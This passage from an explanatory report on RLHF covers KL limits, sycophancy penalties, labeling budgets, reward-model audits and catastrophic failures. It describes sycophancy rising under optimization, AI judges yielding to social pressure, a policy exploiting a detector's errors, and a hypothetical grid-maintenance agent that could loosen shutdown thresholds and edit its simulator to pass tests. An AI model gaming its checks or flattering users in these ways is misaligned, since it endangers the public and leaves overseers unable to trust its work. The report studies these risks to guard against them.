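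### What a tighter limit does to a wrong lesson

Raising λ slows the spread of a wrong answer but doesn't make the model rank the right one above it. The table shows, for two reference policies, how often the trained policy gives the confident wrong answer from the first example.

| λ | Reference gives it 50% of the time | Reference gives it 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 79% | 30% |
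| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |

No value of λ brings the rate below where it started. Shapira and colleagues prove something similar for sycophancy. When the reward favors agreement on average, even a small amount of optimization increases sycophancy, so a stronger penalty shrinks the increase but does not reverse it. OpenAI's rollback was an extreme version of this remedy, and it also undid whatever else the update had improved.

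Pessimism does even less here, because 10,000 consistent labels leave little uncertainty and every member of an ensemble will have learned the same mistake.

A penalty aimed at the known error costs less elsewhere. Shapira and colleagues subtract a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that endorses a user's false belief:

c = λ·ln(m₁/m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/λ) over the reference policy's endorsing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, no penalty is needed. If the confident answer in the table is an endorsing answer, c is 0.41 at every λ, and the policy gives that answer as often as the reference did. Among all policies that don't increase sycophancy, the penalized policy stays closest to ordinary RLHF. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the endorsement, and the policy may learn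 to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training, though they cite earlier experiments in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

### Experts and more time

The remaining option is to improve the judgments themselves. The GPT-4o episode offers some support for using experts, since OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that ordinary users had not reported. Time probably also matters. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, whereas evaluators with three minutes were wrong more than 40% of the time even before RLHF. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time, because the evaluators were also reading a model's arguments.

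Experience and ample time do not always prevent reviewers from missing errors, however. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, asked OpenAI's contractors to review code into which other contractors had inserted subtle bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. They still caught far fewer bugs than AI critics did, partly because they wrote shorter reviews and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely beat the critics but would be expensive to hire.

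### Judging with AI help

People can also judge with help from an AI, which changes what each label records but not the number of labels. OpenAI's critic model, CriticGPT, found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

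Jain and colleagues found that the type of help an AI gives human fact-checkers matters. Their AI was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for the human majority. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could also see the evidence the AI had found, but not its verdict, accuracy reached 91.3%. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them rely too much on the AI.

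The benefit may not last. As people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading forms of help became harmful. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a better result in legal review, where assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost by accepting the other mistakes.

Neither Jain's team nor McAleese's trained an assistant on the improved judgments. The best evidence that assisted labels improve training is still the Skywork project's comparison of labelers with and without assistive tools. Replacing human labelers entirely with an AI judge would introduce other errors. When Wu tested 15 models as judges, the typical model abandoned its original choice about 91% of the time under explicit social pressure.

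### Checking the outcome

When someone can verify the result of a task, the developer can reward correctness instead of how convincing the result seems. Wen and colleagues repeated their training with true correctness as the reward. For programs, this meant passing every test (34 on average) instead of only the two simplest. The models gave more correct answers, and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong ones than after training on the original rewards. On the reading task, the reward covered only the choice of answer, so the arguments became less convincing and evaluators often said they were unsure.

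When an agent installs software, the developer can do the same kind of check by running the program, which shows whether it works even if the agent has hidden every error message. But the check has to cover everything the developer cares about, and qualities such as tone or tact may have no outcome to test.

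## Working out which to do

Tone and tact can't be checked against an outcome, so a developer who wants to improve them has to buy more human preference labels or accept the limit that regularization puts on training. One way to choose is to keep buying labels while the information in the next one is likely to be worth more than it costs, and to rely on regularization after that.

### When the next question costs more than it teaches

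In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved when a robot should stop asking a person which of two movements is better. The robot keeps a list of possible reward functions and a probability for each. A question's information gain is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty the person would have when answering. The best questions therefore have answers that the robot can't predict but the person finds easy to give. The robot subtracts from each question's information gain a penalty for asking it, and should stop when the result is negative for every question.

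In the earlier example of active selection, the five reward models' predictions for the pair with real and invented sources ranged from 30% to 90%, so a label on it would supply about 0.13 bits of information. (The answer to an even yes-or-no question supplies one bit.) For the wedding post, they all predicted between 55% and 59%, so another label would supply about 0.0006 bits. If a label must supply at least 0.01 bits to be worth its price, the developer should buy the first and skip the second. It should stop buying labels once every remaining pair is like the wedding post.

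The proof relies on diminishing returns. The information in different answers partly overlaps, so on average a question adds less after others have been answered. If the best question now would add 0.005 bits less than needed to justify asking it, ten more questions would fall short by at least 0.05 bits in total, and planning further ahead can't turn that into a gain.

But the rule treats all bits of information as equally valuable, whether they concern a minor point of style or an error that ruins the answers. It also requires developers to convert the price of a label from dollars into bits. Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule with simulated users on four robot tasks, where the reward was a weighted sum of known features, and the rule stopped close to the best point. Their 27 human participants answered a fixed number of questions, so that part of the study didn't test when to stop.

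*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) proves that a robot learns most if it gathers demonstrations first and asks its chosen questions afterwards. The robot can choose questions based on what the demonstrations taught it, but demonstrations can't adapt to the questions. By the same reasoning, a developer should use the preference data it already has before paying for selected comparisons.

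### Why a cautious buyer stops too early

In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) measured the value of information by how much it improves decisions. Their agent earns a reward for every action but sees the reward only if it accepts a penalty. They found that an agent that considers the value of only one observation at a time tends to stop observing rewards too soon.

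Suppose a developer is choosing between two policies, and labelers have preferred the first in 52 of 100 comparisons. There is about a one-in-three chance that the second policy is better, and several hundred more labels would probably show if it is. Collecting them can therefore be worthwhile, even though one more label would leave the first policy ahead and so couldn't change the choice.

The robots' rule avoids this trap because even one answer supplies some information, whether or not it changes a decision. A developer cares about the decision, so it has to value labels in batches. Gao and colleagues found that reward models barely beat guessing below about 2,000 comparisons, so a developer who bought 200 labels, saw no improvement and stopped would never collect enough for them to help.

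Calculating the full long-run value is impractical even in simple problems. If an agent has six options, each of which either pays or doesn't, and 10,000 turns, an exact solution has to consider on the order of 10⁴⁸ states of knowledge. Krueger and colleagues propose a shortcut in which the agent estimates how many observations it would take to change its choice of the best option, then compares the total fee for them with the loss it expects from committing now. In their tests, the shortcut never quite beat the other methods, but it held up better when the fee changed.

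In these problems, the best plan is to observe for a while and then stop for good, because an agent that isn't observing learns nothing and has less time left to use anything it might learn later. RLHF is different because training changes the model's answers, so a developer who was right to stop labeling in March may have good reason to start again in June.

Both papers concern small settings. The robots learned a few weights, and Krueger and colleagues, who describe their work as preliminary, used simple choice problems and tiny grid worlds. Neither paper gives a number that a developer of language models could use.

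### A break-even calculation

A rough number can come from the curve that Aouad and colleagues fitted to their results:

gain = a + b√(ln M)

The gain is in standard deviations of quality. If one standard deviation is worth V dollars to the developer, the next label is worth

bV / (2M√(ln M))

The developer should stop buying labels when this equals the price of one. The intercept a drops out, so only the slope b matters. For illustration, the table assumes that V = $200,000 and b = 1, the slope that the ranking scheme in Aouad and colleagues' proof approaches when M is large.

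| Price of a label | Labels at which to stop | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 2.6 million | $26,000 |
| $0.67 | 46,000 | $31,000 |
| $1.30 | 24,000 | $31,000 |
| $16.67 | 2,200 | $36,000 |

The number of labels varies more than a thousandfold across the table, but their total cost changes much less. At the stopping point, the total cost is bV/(2√(ln M)), and √(ln M) rises only from 2.8 to 3.8 over the table. On this curve, a developer should spend 13% to 18% of bV on labels, whatever each label costs.

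The first and last rows are the least reliable. The 1-cent row treats AI labels as equal to human ones, although the errors in AI labels are more consistent. The $16.67 row, which uses the earlier example of a specialist's fee, ends near the point where reward models start to learn.

V, the dollar value of one standard deviation of quality, is the hardest number to estimate, and the stopping point is almost proportional to it. A developer can instead work backwards from its spending. If it has 100,000 labels and pays $1.30 for another, it is acting as if V were at least $880,000. Its managers can probably judge whether that figure is plausible more easily than they can come up with one themselves.

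These figures apply to labels from the original source. Suppose the developer has stopped at 24,000 of them, as the formula recommends, and one label on the current model's outputs is as useful as ten old ones. The first new label is then worth $13. By the same formula, buying new labels remains worthwhile until the collection is equivalent to about 219,000 old ones, which takes 19,500 new labels. They cost about $25,000 and raise quality by 0.33 standard deviations, worth $66,000.

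The factor of ten is also an assumption, since the tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues measured included the effect of choosing which pairs to label. Nobody has fitted the curve to labels on the outputs of a changing policy, and those labels become less useful as the policy changes.

### A $520 audit

Before spending $25,000, a developer can check whether the reward model has become less accurate on the current policy's outputs. The developer draws 400 prompts from the training set, has the current policy write two answers to each, and asks people which is better. At $1.30 a pair, this costs $520. The developer then compares the reward model's accuracy on these pairs with its accuracy on old pairs held out from training.

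An old benchmark can't replace the new pairs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that during training, the reward model scores only the current policy's answers to the training prompts. Its accuracy on other prompts and answers can therefore be misleading.

With 400 pairs, the margin of error is about five percentage points. If the set of old pairs is the same size, the margin on the difference between the two accuracies is six or seven points. A drop of 15 points, like the one at Meta, would be obvious, but a drop of four could easily be chance. Measuring accuracy to within two points takes about 2,000 new pairs.

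A real drop may still not be the reward model's fault, because better answers can be harder to tell apart. If each labeler picks the better answer with probability q, two labelers agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

The agreement rates in the summarization project, 71% before RLHF and 60% afterwards, correspond to q values of 82% and 72%, so even a perfect reward model could have lost ten percentage points of accuracy between the two sets. To allow for this, the developer can have a second person label each new pair and have the same team relabel 400 old ones. The relabeling also guards against a change in the labelers' standards. The full audit takes 1,200 labels and costs $1,560.

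Developers can run the audit without labelers when the problems have known answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on such problems and logged the true correctness of all 25,600 samples in each run. The new reward model's predicted probabilities differed from the true success rates by an average of 7.4 percentage points, compared with 14.1 for a standard judge built on the same model. The gap between reward and truth stayed flat as the policy changed. A developer who saw that gap widen would know to stop training.

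Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a policy slowly, because it gives the policy's likely answers almost the same score. In their theorem, the minimum training time becomes ten times longer when the variance of the scores is a thousand times smaller. This variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If accuracy on new pairs is good but quality has stalled, the developer should check the spread of scores on the policy's answers, which requires no new labels.

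### Matching the remedy to the fault

The table below is a synthesis of the evidence on each remedy. No study has tested it as a set of rules.

| Finding | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls on new outputs but not on old pairs | Go back to the last version people preferred, and label current outputs | The old labels no longer cover what the policy writes |
| Accuracy is low everywhere | Check the labels and the size of the reward model, then buy more labels if there are only a few thousand | More labels of the same quality add little, and a small reward model may be unable to use them |
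| Ensemble members disagree | Score by a low estimate now, and label the pairs they disagree on most | Disagreement shows where data is missing |
| Ensemble members agree, but raters contradict them | Label more answers of that kind, and tighten the overall limit until the labels arrive | The members share an error, so a pessimistic score won't lower it |
| Experts contradict ordinary raters | Stop buying ordinary labels on those questions, and pay experts or check outcomes | More ordinary labels would teach the same mistake more firmly |

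If the audit shows no drop and people still prefer the newest version, the developer doesn't need either remedy yet and can keep training and repeat the audit later. The developer may even find that λ is too high.

For the first row, a developer who can't afford new labels might reweight the old ones, as Ackermann and colleagues propose. Their error bound is proportional to the largest weight on any pair and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. If the largest weight is 100, keeping the same bound takes 10,000 times as many labels as when no weight exceeds one. Exact reweighting is therefore an option early in training, when the policy has moved only a little.

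The order of the checks in the second row matters because the first ones are cheap. Getting a second label for 400 existing pairs costs $520 and shows whether the labels are consistent enough to justify collecting more.

Ensemble members can share an error, so the developer also needs human labels on some pairs where the members agree. The audit's 400 pairs provide these labels because they are random rather than chosen for disagreement.

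The last row requires a small separate test, in which a specialist rechecks 50 of the audited pairs. At $16.67 a pair, this costs about $830. The margin of error is about 14 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a serious conflict. The specialist's disagreement with a label is decisive on a question of fact, but on a question of taste the specialist may want something different from the users.

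### When a rare failure is grave

The break-even rule uses average quality, which is the wrong measure when a failure can't be undone. Suppose one version of an agent scores 1 on every task. Another scores 1.05 on all but one task in 100,000, where it does damage scored at −1,000. The second version has the higher average, at 1.04. Choosing it may be sensible if the developer can repair the damage and pay for the repair out of the gains. If the damage is a death or a long blackout, better results on other tasks don't make up for it.

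Ordinary preference labels are also a poor way to find such failures. A developer who labels 20,000 random pairs has only a one-in-three chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that, the developer would need about 300,000 answers without a failure. Labeling them in pairs, at $1.30 a pair, would cost $195,000. The developer would find the failure far sooner with tests designed to provoke it, though those tests don't measure how often it happens in normal use.

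A comparison also doesn't record whether either answer is acceptable. If both are dangerous, labelers still pick one. In a small control task, *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) found that preferences improved performance faster than another form of feedback but had no obvious effect on safety. The paper's explanation is that plain preferences cannot explicitly express a safety requirement. A developer can also ask labelers whether they would allow each answer at all.

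Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a theoretical reason not to rely on labels alone. They consider an agent that knows its environment well and finds the best possible way to maximize a fixed proxy reward. For the result to be safe, the proxy must contain at least

D / p

bits of information about what people want. Here p is the best chance that a capable agent would have of bringing about any one chosen outcome. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal.

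Suppose outcomes are worth at most 1, the threshold is 0.5, and an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01. D is then 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least D/p, or 2.3 million bits. D is divided by p because the agent needs safe alternatives that it can reach. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so the developer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues think real tasks would require far more information than anyone could supply.

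The theorem's assumptions are strong. In the basic version, an agent that learns one outcome is bad learns nothing about similar outcomes. In a second version, the agent generalizes perfectly within known groups of outcomes but not between them. Real reward models generalize more freely, and today's language models don't search for the exact maximum of a reward when people use them. The bound is a reason for caution about very capable agents, but developers can't use it to work out how many labels a chatbot needs.

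The same paper has a more hopeful theorem, called Goldilocks' Law. However little information the developer can supply, some proxy and some strength of KL penalty give a better result than an agent with no information. The only condition is that some of the seemingly equal starting policies are in fact better than others. The theorem doesn't show that the developer's own reward model is such a proxy, or how to find the right strength.

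To reduce the risk of catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues recommend staying close to a base policy or stopping training early, though they note that both limit what the AI can achieve. They suggest that continuing to learn preferences might reduce the risk without that loss, because people could react to what the AI does and the AI could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. But their theorems cover only rewards fixed in advance, leaving open when updating the reward would prevent a catastrophe.

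A tighter limit is therefore useful as a temporary measure. It takes effect at once, while labels can take weeks, and it can block failures that nobody has thought to label. After an irreversible accident, a label on what went wrong comes too late. A cap on how much more likely any answer can become is safer than a KL limit. If the reference policy fails once in a million answers, a KL limit of only 0.1 nats still allows a policy that fails in 1.2% of them, while a cap of 21 times, as in the χPO example, would keep the failure rate below about one in 48,000. Neither limit helps if the reference policy is itself dangerous.

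The developer also needs the right standard for judging the agent's performance. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that distance from the best possible result can't separate a disappointing agent from a disastrous one. They instead compare performance with a baseline, which is what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, and a lower level, which is the value of a world that has no connection to what people want. In their grid-world example, the baseline is 7.8 and the lower level is 0, so an agent that scores 3.9 has undone half of what people had achieved.

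This definition still uses an average. An agent that scores 8 in 999 runs out of 1,000 and 0 in the other averages 7.99, which is above the baseline. Under the definition, this agent is not catastrophic, even though it destroys everything in one run in a thousand. If grave failures are possible, a developer should therefore set a separate limit on how often they may happen, and not loosen it to raise average quality.

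### A low-stakes case

Suppose a company has an app that summarizes film reviews. The company has 24,000 old labels, which cost $1.30 each, and it values one standard deviation of quality at $200,000. Users have begun to prefer last month's version to the newest one. In the audit, the reward model is right on 71% of old pairs and 59% of new ones, and labelers agree with one another as often as before.

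The 12-point drop is well outside the margin of error, and steady agreement rules out harder comparisons as the cause. This case matches the first row of the table. The company goes back to last month's version the same day, which costs nothing and puts no one at risk.

The company then has to decide whether to pay for a new round. Staff time and retraining would cost $10,000 on top of the labels. If a label on current outputs is worth ten old ones, a round of 19,500 labels is worth $66,000 and costs about $35,000. The round would break even if each new label were worth only about 2.6 old ones, so the company doesn't need to be confident about the factor of ten.

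The company starts by buying 5,000 labels for $6,500. Under the same assumptions, these would provide about half the value of the full round, and the batch is large enough to avoid the mistake of judging labels one at a time. After retraining, the company has people compare the new policy with last month's on 1,000 prompts. If the new policy wins clearly, the company buys more labels. If the two are level, it keeps last month's version with its tighter limit and spends the money elsewhere.

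### A high-stakes case

Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent could reduce outages by loosening the thresholds, and pass the tests by changing the simulator. This would increase its reward but also the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

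Suppose the utility's programmers prefer the new agent's changes in 65% of comparisons, and every reward model in the ensemble agrees. A specialist in grid protection reviews 50 of the changes and finds two that weaken a shutdown threshold. This case matches the last row of the table, and the failure may be irreversible, so neither the average win rate nor the break-even rule is relevant any longer.

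The utility keeps the new agent out of service. It loses little by waiting, because its staff can keep running the grid as they do now. It also blocks the agent from editing protection thresholds or the simulator, since a KL limit would only make such changes less common.

The utility then pays specialists to label changes chosen to tempt the agent into weakening the protections. Each review costs $16.67, so $5,000 covers about 300. If the specialists find no failures, the utility can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such changes is below 1%. An agent that made 10,000 similar changes a year could still make up to 100 dangerous ones.

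The utility can use the specialists' judgments to retrain the reward model and let the agent work on billing or reporting code, where it can reverse a mistake. It should keep the block on protection code and have a specialist approve any change there after testing it on a simulator that the agent can't edit.
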